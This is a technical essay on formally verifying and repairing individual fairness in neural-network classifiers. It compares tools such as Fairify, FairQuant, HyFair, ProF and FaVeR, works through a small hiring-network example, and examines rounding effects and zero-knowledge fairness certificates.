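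If population data is missing, Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues recommend the unweighted volume as a substitute. The same network was fairest by both measures in 11 of 16 trials. The two values can differ greatly, however. For the smaller Adult networks without any correction, the average unfair volume was 0.29, but the weighted difference was 0.04.

The advantage over a solver is again that the method returns a measurement instead of a single counterexample. The measurement is exact for the unweighted volume. The weighted measures are estimates, because the computation divides the domain into a grid and treats the population density as constant in each cell. The grid also limits the method to a few continuous features. With 11 of them and ten intervals each, there are 100 billion cells. Eleven categorical features with ten values each would also have 100 billion combinations. Borca-Tasciuc and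 colleagues list three datasets but report results for only two, leaving out a medical dataset with 11 continuous and 11 categorical features.

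## Reading the verdict: what fair, unfair and undecided establish

A solver searches for violations, so SAT means that the network is unfair and UNSAT means that it is fair. Zhang and Sun mixed these up when they reported that Fairify checked 21 cells of AC7, an income network, and that "15 are falsified and 6 are undecided". In the results that Biswas and Rajan published for this run, 15 cells are UNSAT, six are unknown and none is SAT. Fairify therefore proved fairness in 15 cells, or in 12 excluding the three verdicts that came from heuristic pruning.

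Zhang and Sun also give the time for these cells as 178.1 minutes. That figure appears to be the average number of seconds per cell, since 21 cells at that rate take about 62 minutes, which matches the one-hour limit. Despite both errors, their larger point that trained networks are much harder to verify seems to hold. They were comparing AC7 with an untrained income network, which Fairify proved fair at about 0.14 seconds per cell.

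AC7 is unfair, but the evidence comes from other tools. For example, Kim and colleagues found 25,588 counterexample pairs that differ only in sex, whereas Fairify's query was about race.

The word "verified" is also ambiguous. Biswas and Rajan write that Fairify verified 19 of their 25 networks, meaning that it reached a verdict, and all 19 verdicts were "unfair". Zhang and Sun use "verified" only for networks that a tool has proved fair, so by their usage Fairify verified none of the 25.

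Without the negation, the solver would answer SAT for almost any network, fair or unfair. Akash and colleagues write the query as an implication, "if the precondition holds, then the postcondition holds", and add that the solver can construct counterexamples if this is unsatisfiable. But a solver given that implication searches for a pair that makes it true. For the hiring network, it could return the man and woman with a score of 5 and five years of experience, whom the network treats alike. Running the query first on a network with a known answer, such as the hiring network, exposes this kind of mistake.

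### One unfair pair or a whole unfair region

Fairify calls a cell SAT if it contains at least one violating pair. FairQuant calls a region unfair only if every pair in it violates fairness. Its definition of an unfair region requires different labels for "any two individuals" who differ only in the sensitive feature. "Any" could mean "some" or "every", but the algorithm shows that it means "every".

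In the hiring network, the cell with scores of 1 to 3 and up to two years of experience contains nine pairs, three of which violate fairness. Fairify returns SAT for this cell, while FairQuant leaves it undecided. The three pairs with a score of 1 and one to three years of experience are unfair in both senses, because the network accepts all three women and rejects all three men.

The credit network GC-3 shows how far apart the two readings can be. Kim and colleagues ran both tools on it, with age as the sensitive feature:

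| | Fairify | FairQuant |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 6 of 201 cells (3.0%) | 58.4% of the domain |
| Unfair | 194 cells with at least one violating pair | No region in which every pair violates fairness |
| Undecided | 1 cell | 41.6% of the domain |
| Counterexample pairs found | 194 | 25,963 |

GC-3 is unfair to some people, but to fewer than 97%. Fairify's column could be misread as showing that it is unfair to 97% of people, and FairQuant's as showing that it is unfair to nobody. If the cells are about equally large, the six fair ones account for 3 of the 58 percentage points that FairQuant found fair. The other 55 points lie in the remaining 195 cells, so on average more than half of the pairs in those cells are fair, even though Fairify found a violation in all but one of the cells.

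FairQuant reports an unfair share of 0% for all 25 of Biswas and Rajan's networks, even though it found counterexamples in every one. The zeros are partly due to its early stopping rule. Once it samples a violation in a small box, it stops dividing that box, so it may never reach a smaller box in which every pair violates fairness.

"Undecided" also has two meanings. In Fairify, a cell is unknown when the solver ran out of time, and a faster computer might settle it. FairQuant also uses the label for boxes that contain both fair and unfair pairs, and more time cannot make such a box wholly fair or wholly unfair. The label is not evidence of fairness in either case. Later searches found violations in all six networks that Fairify first left undecided, although those in GC-5 concern age, not sex.

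### Shares of a domain and shares of people

A certified share of 58% means that the network is certified as fair on 58% of the input box's volume, in which every combination of feature values counts equally. A cell of people in their eighties who work 51 to 60 hours a week counts as much as an equally large cell of people in their thirties who work about 40. The share of applicants whom the network treats fairly can therefore differ from 58%.

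In the hiring network, 24 of the 30 pairs are fair, or 80% of the domain. Suppose the firm advertises a junior post, and half of the applicants have a score of 1 and at most three years of experience. All four pairs in that group violate fairness. If the other applicants are spread evenly over the remaining 26 pairs, two of which are violations, the label depends on sex for about 54% of applicants. If every applicant had a score of 3 or more, that figure would be zero, but the certified share would still be 80%.

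A very high certified share can also leave room for many violations. The 0.2% of the German Credit domain that FairQuant left undecided for GC-5 contains more than 800 billion possible individuals. The dataset has only 1,000 people, and one cannot tell from the certified share how many of them are in the undecided part.

Kim and colleagues note that their method could weight each box by how common its members are. For people already on record, it is simpler to run the network again with each of the other sensitive values. Zhang and Sun did this with test data. An ordinary network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam gave a different answer for 74% of them when only their gender changed. For a health dataset, a network trained with an existing fairness method kept the same label for 99.1% of people but changed it for the other 393.

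The two figures complement each other. A count over existing records reflects the actual population but leaves out future applicants, and a certified region includes them by covering everyone who could fall within it.

### How far the outcomes spread

A counterexample pair shows that two sensitive values lead to different labels. If there are dozens of values, it is also useful to know how widely the scores vary among them. In December 2025, Akash and colleagues proposed measuring this by taking one combination of non-sensitive features, running the network with every combination of sensitive ones, and sorting the scores into bands 0.05 wide. If the scores fall into k different bands, or clusters, the network is "k-discriminant" at that point.

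There are 20 bands between 0 and 1, ten on each side of the usual threshold of 0.5. If k is above 10, some probabilities must fall on each side of the threshold, so the labels differ too. A smaller k may be harmless. In the hiring network, a woman with a score of 4 and one year of experience gets a probability of 0.863, and the matching man gets 0.838. The network accepts both, and their probabilities differ by only 0.025, but they count as two clusters because 0.85 is a boundary between bands.

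To find high values of k, the tool HyFair first uses a mixed-integer solver to get one pair with clearly different scores. It then searches at random from that pair using simulated annealing, which usually moves to inputs with a higher k but sometimes accepts a lower one to avoid getting stuck. In four-hour searches of 18 networks, the highest k averaged between 16.5 and 20 for the 12 income networks and between 6 and 9 for the six bank networks. The bank networks may have a lower k partly because their data has fewer sensitive values to try.

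For the income network AC2, which has 90 combinations of sensitive values, the search found people whose scores fell into 19 of the 20 bands when only their sensitive values changed. The lowest and highest scores for such a person are at least 0.85 apart. On average, fewer than four of the 2,245 discriminatory inputs in a search reached 19 bands.

A network that discriminates less often can discriminate more severely. In AC7, only 0.4% of the inputs the search tried showed any discrimination by this measure, but the worst had scores in 16 or 17 bands. In the bank network BM1, 57% of the inputs tried showed discrimination, but none had scores in more than nine bands. A developer with thousands of counterexamples could use k to decide which to examine first.

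HyFair also tries to describe where the worst cases occur. It samples 5,000 inputs near a bad one, marks the 5% with the highest k and trains a decision tree to separate them from the rest. For AC2, one rule covers people who work roughly 39 to 64 hours a week, are not married to a civilian spouse, have certain types of employer and countries of origin, and report capital gains of at most $11,000. HyFair tests a rule by sampling inputs that break it. For the income network AC12, the average k was 19 for inputs that followed the rules and 1.8 for inputs that broke them.

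The highest k that a search finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum. To prove that no input exceeds k, a solver would need k + 1 copies of the network, which Akash and colleagues consider intractable as k grows.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most proofs treat a network as a function on real numbers, but a deployed network rounds the result of nearly every calculation. Rounding usually changes an output very little, and such a small change matters only if the output is very close to the threshold. The hiring network has one such case, the man with a score of 1 and no experience, whose exact output is 0.

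In double precision, the 64-bit format that many programs use by default, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The first neuron gives 2·1 + 0.5·1 + 1.2·0 = 2.5, with no rounding error.
2. The second neuron starts with −0.2·1, adds 0.7·1 and then adds 0.4·0. Binary numbers can't represent 0.2 or 0.7 exactly, and the result is 0.49999999999999994 instead of 0.5.
3. The output neuron computes 0.2·2.5, which rounds to exactly 0.5, and subtracts the second neuron's value.

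The output is 2^(−54), or about 5.6 × 10^(−17). It is above 0, so the deployed network accepts him, and the six violations become five. Other ways of doing the same calculation give other results:

| Calculation | Man's output | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic with the printed weights | 0 | Negative |
| Double precision, rounding after every step | 5.6 × 10^(−17) | Positive |
| Exact arithmetic with the weights as stored in double precision | 8.3 × 10^(−17) | Positive |
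| Single precision, rounding after every step | 0 | Negative |
| Single precision, multiplying 0.2·h1 and subtracting h2 in one step | 7.5 × 10^(−9) | Positive |

The last row matters because many processors can combine a multiplication with an addition or subtraction and round only once. The same network file can then give different results for this man on two computers.

In this example, rounding removes a violation, but it can also create one. Take a network with the output

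o = ReLU(16,777,216·s + 1) − ReLU(16,777,216·s),

where s is 0 or 1. In exact arithmetic the output is always 1, so the network accepts everyone and a solver can prove it fair. Single precision cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. The output for s = 1 is then 0, and the deployed network rejects everyone in that group.

Training is unlikely to produce such weights, but someone who wanted a false certificate could choose them deliberately. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision and order of the calculations and change their behaviour in response. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. According to the paper, some verifiers guarantee bounds on the exact output, but none of those tested guaranteed bounds on the output that the deployed program computes.

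A safety margin can sometimes account for rounding in the deployed network. If rounding never changes an output by more than m, the solver can search for pairs with y ≥ −m and y′ ≤ m, or the reverse. An UNSAT answer then also holds for the deployed network. This works for the hiring network on applicants with scores of 3 or more, whose outputs are all at least 0.4. But it cannot certify a network that both accepts and rejects people over a continuous domain, because the output must be 0 somewhere, and a pair at that point would count as a violation.

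A network that does not take the sensitive feature as input avoids the problem, as long as the computer performs the same operations in the same order for both people. The two calculations are then identical, including their rounding errors.

### What a fair network can still do

If a network f is individually fair, the label it assigns depends only on the non-sensitive features x. Fairness means that, for any fixed sensitive value s0, f(x, s) = f(x, s0) for every x and s, so the owner could replace everyone's sensitive value with s0 without changing any decision.

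Deleting the sensitive feature or entering the same value for everyone can make verification unnecessary. If the hiring firm entered "female" for every applicant, all six violations would disappear. Verification is still useful when the firm has a reason to keep the feature, or when an auditor has to judge a network that someone else built and the auditor cannot change its inputs.

Neither deletion nor verification removes proxies such as zip codes, which can preserve most of a gap between groups. Suppose the hiring firm replaces the sex column with a question about military service and keeps the network's weights the same. In the firm's country, the answer matches sex for 90% of men and 90% of women. If men and women are both spread evenly over the 30 combinations of score and experience, the original network accepts 93% of women and 73% of men, and the new one accepts 91% of women and 75%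 of men. Four fifths of the gap remains, but the new network passes the fairness check automatically because it has no sex input.

### When fairness may require the sensitive feature

Proxies show that the strict property can be too weak, but a more serious objection is that it can forbid the fairer decision. Dwork and colleagues imagined a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering, while the most talented students in the rest of the population go into finance. An employer that looks for economics graduates without considering group membership would then select the wrong people from the minority. Interpreting the same degree differently for the two groups would be more accurate and arguably fairer, but it would violate strict individual fairness.

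Kusner, Loftus and colleagues ask in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) whether a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group from the start. They use a causal model to specify which other features would then have been different. A verifier instead changes only the sensitive feature.

The hiring network shows how the two tests can conflict. It requires men to score one point more than women with the same experience. Suppose that interviewers are biased and give every man one point more than they would have given him as a woman, while sex affects nothing else. The network rejects a man with a score of 2 and four years of experience, and it would also have rejected him as a woman, with a score of 1. Every other applicant would also get the same decision as the other sex, because the higher threshold for men cancels the interviewers' bias. The network is therefore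 counterfactually fair, despite its six violations of individual fairness. A network that applied the women's threshold to everyone would pass the strict check, but it would accept this man only because of the interviewers' extra point.

Kim and colleagues describe individual fairness as a non-probabilistic form of counterfactual fairness. This description is correct only if the sensitive feature does not influence the other features.

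The usual reply is that a causal model is much harder to justify than a list of input ranges. The same hiring network would discriminate against men if the interviewers were unbiased, and an auditor cannot tell from its weights whether they were. Two auditors who check the strict property with the same precondition should get the same answer, whatever they believe about the interviewers.

Later critics have challenged both approaches. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2020 that sex is not a separate trait that causes a person's other characteristics, because many of its supposed effects are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in a given society. If they are right, it is unclear what it means to change only someone's sex, whether in a causal model or in a column of data. In an extreme case, a verifier changes a person's sex to male but still records them as a wife. Will Fleisher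 argued in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (2021) that treating similar people similarly is not enough for fairness. For example, a network that rejects everyone for no good reason passes the strict check. Fleisher also argued that deciding who is similar already requires moral judgements.

These objections count against treating a certificate as proof that a decision process is fair, but the narrower finding still has value. A counterexample pair shows that a network uses a sensitive feature directly, and whoever deploys the network should have to explain why. Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues use the legal distinction between disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group, and disparate impact, where seemingly neutral criteria favour one group. They quantify disparate treatment by measuring whose label would change with group membership, and disparate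 impact by measuring net preference. A certificate of individual fairness addresses only disparate treatment, so it makes sense to report a measure like net preference alongside it.

### Showing the verdict without showing the network

An outsider can confirm a counterexample pair by submitting both applications. A proof of fairness is harder for an outsider to check, because this normally requires the classifier's weights, which companies often want to keep secret.

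Zero-knowledge proofs can avoid this problem by letting one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, a string of data that hides them but prevents the company from swapping in others later. It then proves that the committed weights satisfy the property. An applicant also needs a proof that the decision about them came from those weights, since the company could otherwise certify one network and use another.

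FairProof (Yadav and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to local fairness. According to *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026), FairProof works through every combination of active and inactive neurons, so it can handle only networks with about 100 parameters. FairZK and OATH (both 2025) prove statements about aggregate statistics, not individuals.

Zhong and colleagues built a faster system, PANDA. It uses CROWN, which bounds a network's outputs with linear functions, much as FairQuant does. The company finds the bounds privately and proves only that they are correct, which takes far less work than proving every step of the search.

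For a ReLU neuron, this check needs only two equations. The upper bound on the neuron's output is the same sloping line that FairQuant uses, and the equations confirm that it meets the ReLU function at both ends of the neuron's range. Because ReLU is convex, it cannot rise above the line between them. For the sigmoid and similar curves, PANDA checks four points.

PANDA's largest test networks had 2.9 million parameters. With ReLU neurons, a proof took just under four minutes to generate and about ten seconds to check. CROWN alone took less than half a second, so secrecy made the computation roughly 500 times slower. On one of FairProof's test networks, a small one for the Adult data, PANDA took 35 seconds, about half as long as FairProof, but FairProof's proofs were smaller and faster to check.

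PANDA proves statements about local robustness. If the region around an input includes every sensitive value, robustness implies fairness for everyone in that region. The hiring firm could cover the applicants with scores of 4 and 5 this way, because the network accepts all of them. But certifying a whole domain would require many such regions, and PANDA, like FairQuant, could never certify a region that contains both accepted and rejected applicants.

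PANDA rounds all numbers to integers before it proves anything, so its guarantee applies to the rounded calculation and not to the floating-point network that the company runs. Zhong and colleagues found only small differences in most of their tests, but they did not prove a limit on the error. Azkaban, a competing system from 2026, accounts for this rounding, but its proofs are slower and larger. The version of PANDA that Zhong and colleagues timed also lacks the final layer of cryptography that hides the weights. They estimate that adding it would increase the time by only a small factor.

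Zhong and colleagues also warn that companies could present certificates selectively. The hiring firm could publish a valid certificate for applicants with scores of 4 and 5 and say nothing about those with scores of 1 and 2, where all six violations occur. Since the weights would stay secret, outsiders could discover the violations only by testing applications themselves.

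## Acting on the result: repairing a network or training it to be fair

Individual fairness does not specify which label the two applicants in a pair should share, so a firm that wants to repair the six violations in the hiring network has to choose. The simplest repair is to set the two weights on the sex input, 0.5 and 0.7, to zero. The network then classifies everyone as it used to classify women, so it accepts the six men it used to reject, and nobody else's label changes.

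The firm could just as easily fix everyone's sex at 1, by adding constants of 0.5 and 0.7 to the two sums, or at any value in between. The table shows the outputs for the six violating pairs:

| Score, experience | Original, woman / man | Sex fixed at 0 | Sex fixed at 0.5 | Sex fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.40 / 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 1, 1 | 0.44 / −0.16 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
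| 1, 2 | 0.28 / −0.32 | 0.28 | −0.02 | −0.32 |
| 1, 3 | 0.12 / −0.48 | 0.12 | −0.18 | −0.48 |
| 2, 4 | 0.56 / −0.04 | 0.56 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| 2, 5 | 0.40 / −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.20 |

All three repairs make the network fair, but the first accepts all 12 of these applicants, the second accepts eight and the third accepts none. Each effectively deletes the sensitive feature, so proxies for it can still influence the result. Replacing the feature with zero can also be a poor choice. If a network takes age in years, setting the weights on age to zero treats everyone's age as zero, and using a typical age instead would probably reduce accuracy less.

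*FETA* (Mohammadi, Sivaraman and Farnadi, 2022) leaves the network's weights unchanged and corrects each decision as the network makes it. Everyone with the same non-sensitive features gets the label the network gives to most of them. This works well with five race codes, but with two sexes every violation is a tie, so the firm again has to choose the label.

A more complicated repair is worthwhile only if it keeps more accuracy than these simple ones or achieves a broader kind of fairness, because any network that is fair in the strict sense makes the same decisions as one whose sensitive input is fixed. The researchers who developed the four main methods below did not compare them with fixing the sensitive input.

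### ProF: a proof for 100 neighbourhoods

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* presents ProF, which repairs a network in the neighbourhoods of 100 people from its training data. A person's neighbourhood contains everyone who counts as similar to them. ProF tries to make the network give everyone in a neighbourhood the same label.

The first step changes every layer except the last. ProF bounds the output of each neuron in the last hidden layer over a neighbourhood and adds up the widths of these ranges. It then trains the network for 200 rounds to reduce this total while keeping the network's predictions accurate on up to 500 training examples.

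For job applicants with a score of 1 and three years of experience, h1 ranges from 5.6 to 6.1 and h2 from 1.0 to 1.7. The total width is 1.2, the sum of the two weights on sex. Reducing this width therefore shrinks those weights gradually instead of setting them to zero at once. Cutting both weights to a tenth of their current values would be enough to make all 30 pairs fair, although men would still need 0.1 points more than women if scores could be any real number.

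This training guarantees nothing by itself, so the second step computes new weights for the last layer. A mixed-integer program searches for the smallest total change that puts all outputs within each neighbourhood on the same side of the threshold. It needs one binary variable per neighbourhood to choose the side, however large the network is. The unknown weights multiply the unknown outputs of the hidden neurons, and a linear solver cannot handle such products. ProF avoids these products by using linear programming duality to replace the search for the worst case in a neighbourhood with an equivalent problem in which the unknown weights appear only linearly.

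Suppose we apply only this second step to the hiring network, with the pair at (1,3) as the only neighbourhood. Lowering the weight on h1 from 0.2 to just under 0.179 makes the network reject both applicants, while accepting both would require raising it to 0.279. The program minimises the change to the weights, so it lowers the weight, and the network now rejects the woman it had accepted.

Tight bounds keep the change to the weight small. With separate ranges for h1 and h2, the program would also have to reject an imaginary applicant with the highest h1 and the lowest h2, and the weight would have to fall to 0.164. ProF therefore uses symbolic bounds, much as FairQuant does.

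With a weight of 0.178, the network still has six violations. The pair at (1,3) is now fair, but the pair at (2,3) no longer is, because the man's output has fallen from 0.12 to −0.06. The theorems behind ProF likewise cover only the neighbourhoods used in the repair. Its effect on everyone else is a measurement, here averaged over nine combinations of dataset and sensitive feature:

| People checked | Unfairly treated before | Unfairly treated after | Reduction | Basis |
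|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 used in the repair | 9.22% | 0% | 100% | Proof |
| Everyone in the dataset | 10.56% | 0.43% | 95.93% | Measurement |
| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 0.33% | 93.16% | Measurement |

GRFT, the best earlier method in the comparison, achieved reductions of 71% and 73% in the last two rows. ProF took an average of 18 seconds and lowered accuracy by 2.27 percentage points.

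ProF's repairs were less effective than average for race in the Adult data. After repair, 1.48% of people, or about 720, still got a label that depended on their race, compared with 0.64% for GRFT. Tools that search for violations found 84% to 95% fewer of them on average after ProF's repairs, but for race in the Adult data, one tool still found 74% as many as before.

On German Credit, both repaired networks have no violations left by any measure. However, their accuracy is 69.67%, about what approving everyone would achieve, so they may now give nearly every applicant the same decision.

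ProF's clearest advantage over fixing the sensitive input is that it can handle broader definitions of similarity. In one experiment, people also counted as similar if their weekly work hours differed by at most one. Only a network that ignores work hours could be fair in this sense over a whole domain, because a chain of similar people connects any two values. ProF can prove fairness for 100 neighbourhoods because they need not form such a chain. Across six such experiments, the average share of people in the dataset with a violation fell from 6.68% to 0.52%.

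### FaVeR: repair guided by counterexamples

A repair can also aim for a proof over the whole domain. Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, present FaVeR, which alternates between verifying a network and changing it:

1. A solver that works much like an SMT solver searches the domain for a counterexample pair. If none exists, FaVeR returns the network as fair.
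2. Otherwise, FaVeR compares each neuron's output for the two people. It selects the neurons whose difference is at least halfway between the smallest and the largest.
3. It adjusts the weights leading into these neurons, starting from the last layer, and reverses any change that costs too much accuracy.
4. It returns to the first step.

If FaVeR stops because the solver finds no pair, this proves the network fair over the whole domain, provided that the solver is correct. But FaVeR can also stop because it reaches its limit on rounds. Fayyazi and colleagues prove that the procedure ends and that small changes reduce the difference between the two people's raw outputs, but neither theorem guarantees a fair network.

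The second theorem also fails for the hiring network. The printed rule subtracts a fraction of each weight's absolute value, so positive weights shrink but negative ones become more negative. For the pair at (1,3), the two outputs differ by 0.6, just enough for FaVeR to select the output neuron. If the rule's two step-size constants multiply to 0.1, the output weights change from 0.2 and −1 to 0.188 and −1.06, and the difference grows to 0.648, which the proof assumes cannot happen for a selected neuron.

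The intended rule was probably to shrink every weight towards zero. This would multiply every applicant's output by 0.94, reducing the difference to 0.564 but changing no labels. Only changes to other neurons could then repair the network. Since FaVeR runs the solver again after each round, a bad update can waste time or reduce accuracy but cannot lead to a false proof.

Fayyazi and colleagues tested 26 networks, most of them from earlier work on verification. FaVeR found violations in 23 and classified the other three as fair. After the repairs, the solver found no counterexample pair in any network, and accuracy had fallen by at most 2.3 percentage points. On average, verification took about a twentieth as long as it did with Fairify.

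Many of the repaired networks may be constant, however. All five German Credit networks ended with an accuracy of exactly 69.33%. One of them, GC-5, had this accuracy from the start, and the solver found nothing to repair in it. REGLO, an earlier and quite different method, also averaged 69.33% on this dataset. Probably all these networks approve everyone. Four of the five bank networks likewise ended at 86.88%, and most clients in that dataset decline the bank's offer.

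The income networks are better evidence that FaVeR can preserve useful predictions. AC-9 kept its accuracy of 83.95%, while the share of sampled similar pairs that got different labels fell from 13.3% to zero. In AC-2, though, 5.3% of such pairs still got different labels after the repair. This would contradict the proof if the sampling used the same definition of similarity as the solver, but the sampling may have used a looser one.

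The verdict on AC-4 is also doubtful. FaVeR declared this network fair with respect to race, but Fairify, using smaller cells, found violations in 15 of them. The two groups may have tested different versions of the networks, since their published accuracies for AC-7 differ (81% and 85%). Running the network on one of Fairify's counterexample pairs would settle the question.

### Certificates for one person at a time

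Developers can also aim for fairness during training. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) divides the network into an encoder, which turns a person's features into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which makes a decision from that list. It trains the encoder to give similar people similar lists and the classifier to ignore small differences between lists.

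To certify the decision about one person, a mixed-integer program computes the greatest possible distance between that person's list and the list of any similar person. A second program then checks that the classifier gives the same label to every list within that distance. Two organisations can divide the work, because whoever builds the classifier needs to know only the distance, not the definition of similarity.

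In the Adult data, where only sex could vary, the share of test subjects with a certificate rose from 79.9% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 83.3% to 83.1%. In data on law students, where race and sex could both vary, this share rose only from 25.6% to 51.1%. The method also handles small differences in numerical features. With these included, the certified share in a health insurance dataset rose from 24.7% to 97.3% with no change in accuracy.

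These certificates are local, so each new applicant needs a new one, which takes about a second or less to compute. A person without a certificate may still be treated fairly, because the distance check also covers lists that belong to no similar person.

Ruoss and colleagues warn that a classifier that always predicts the more common outcome is perfectly fair. On the law student data, such a classifier would be 73.7% accurate. They therefore report the share of each outcome in their data so that readers can tell whether a fair network has learned anything.

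### Starting with a fair network

Zhang and Sun aim for a guarantee over the whole domain without verifying the trained network. They start with a network that Fairify has proved fair and then train it in a way that is supposed to keep it fair. Their initial networks have small random weights, and Fairify proved all six fair in 2 to 38 minutes each. The table compares their accuracy with the share of the more common outcome in the test data used by Ruoss and colleagues:

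| Dataset | Accuracy of the initial network | Share of the more common outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| Bank | 71.0% | Not listed |
| German Credit | 75.55% | 71.0% |
| COMPAS | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Health | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Law | 73.7% | 73.7% |

Four of the six figures match exactly, so these networks almost certainly give everyone the same label. (The German Credit figure cannot come from a single test, because a test set of 200 people allows only multiples of 0.5%.) Zhang and Sun acknowledge that fair initial networks often have little practical use. The proofs show that a fair starting point is easy to find, but the guarantee for the final network depends entirely on the training.

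That training uses randomised response, a technique that survey researchers developed to protect people who answer sensitive questions. Each time the network sees a training example, the program keeps the true sensitive value with probability

p = e^γ / (e^γ + K − 1)

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other K − 1 values at random. With two sexes and γ = 0, p is one half, so the recorded sex is a coin flip and contains no information about the person. Zhang and Sun choose γ so that the sensitive feature has no effect on the weights on average.

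### How strong the guarantee is

Zhang and Sun's fairness guarantee does not hold because it relies on an average. In their main theorem, they claim only that the network is "expected to be" fair after one update, and in the proof they let the variance of certain neurons go to zero. In a supporting lemma, they treat each update as so small that a linear approximation is exact. They then state, without further proof, that the trained network is "guaranteed" to be fair.

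A network with a single weight shows the problem. Let its output be w·s, where s is −1 for women and 1 for men, and let w start at 0. Everyone's output is then 0, so the network is fair. In the first update, each training example pushes w up or down by the same amount. The direction depends on the outcome and on a random s, so the average push is zero, as the theorem requires. But w stays at 0 only if the pushes balance. With Zhang and Sun's batch size of 64, the chance of this is about 10%. Otherwise w becomes positive or negative, and the network accepts one sex and rejects the other.

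Larger batches make big deviations less likely, and Zhang and Sun bound their probability, but that probability never reaches zero. Later updates tend to push the weight back towards 0, because a random feature does not help prediction. The trained network should therefore be nearly insensitive to the sensitive feature. This may be enough if the inputs are whole numbers, as with the hiring network when its weights on sex are a tenth of their original size. If the inputs are continuous, even a tiny effect can change the label of someone close enough to the threshold.

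Fairify also proves only that two people get the same label, while the lemma starts from the assumption that they have the same raw output. A network with small random weights can easily give two people the same label but different raw outputs.

The experiments are consistent with this near-insensitivity. For all nine combinations of dataset and sensitive feature, changing the sensitive feature changed no one's label in the test data. On the Adult data, accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 83.3% for ordinary training, and training took only 2% longer. The largest loss was on COMPAS, where accuracy fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. The networks clearly do not give everyone the same label, but finding no violations in the test data does not prove that there are none elsewhere. The German Credit result, based on 200 test subjects, is still consistent with a violation rate of up to about 1.5% among similar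 applicants.

Some of the figures for competing methods are doubtful. Zhang and Sun report that under ordinary training, only 25.6% of law students and 64.1% of health patients were treated fairly when their gender changed. Ruoss and colleagues report the same percentages for the people they could certify when a second feature, race or age, could also vary. If Zhang and Sun took their numbers from there, the claim that gender alone changed the prediction for 74% of law students is unfounded.

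Zhang and Sun did not run Fairify on any of the trained networks, because they consider verification after training unnecessary. On the project's website, they describe the final model as certified, but "not because we checked it afterwards". Checking would have been difficult, since Fairify got through only 21 of 16,000 cells before time ran out on AC7, a trained network with the same number of hidden neurons as their main design.

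Holding the sensitive input constant after training would be an easier way to obtain the guarantee. It would remove any small remaining dependence on that input, and it would change no labels if the network is already fair.
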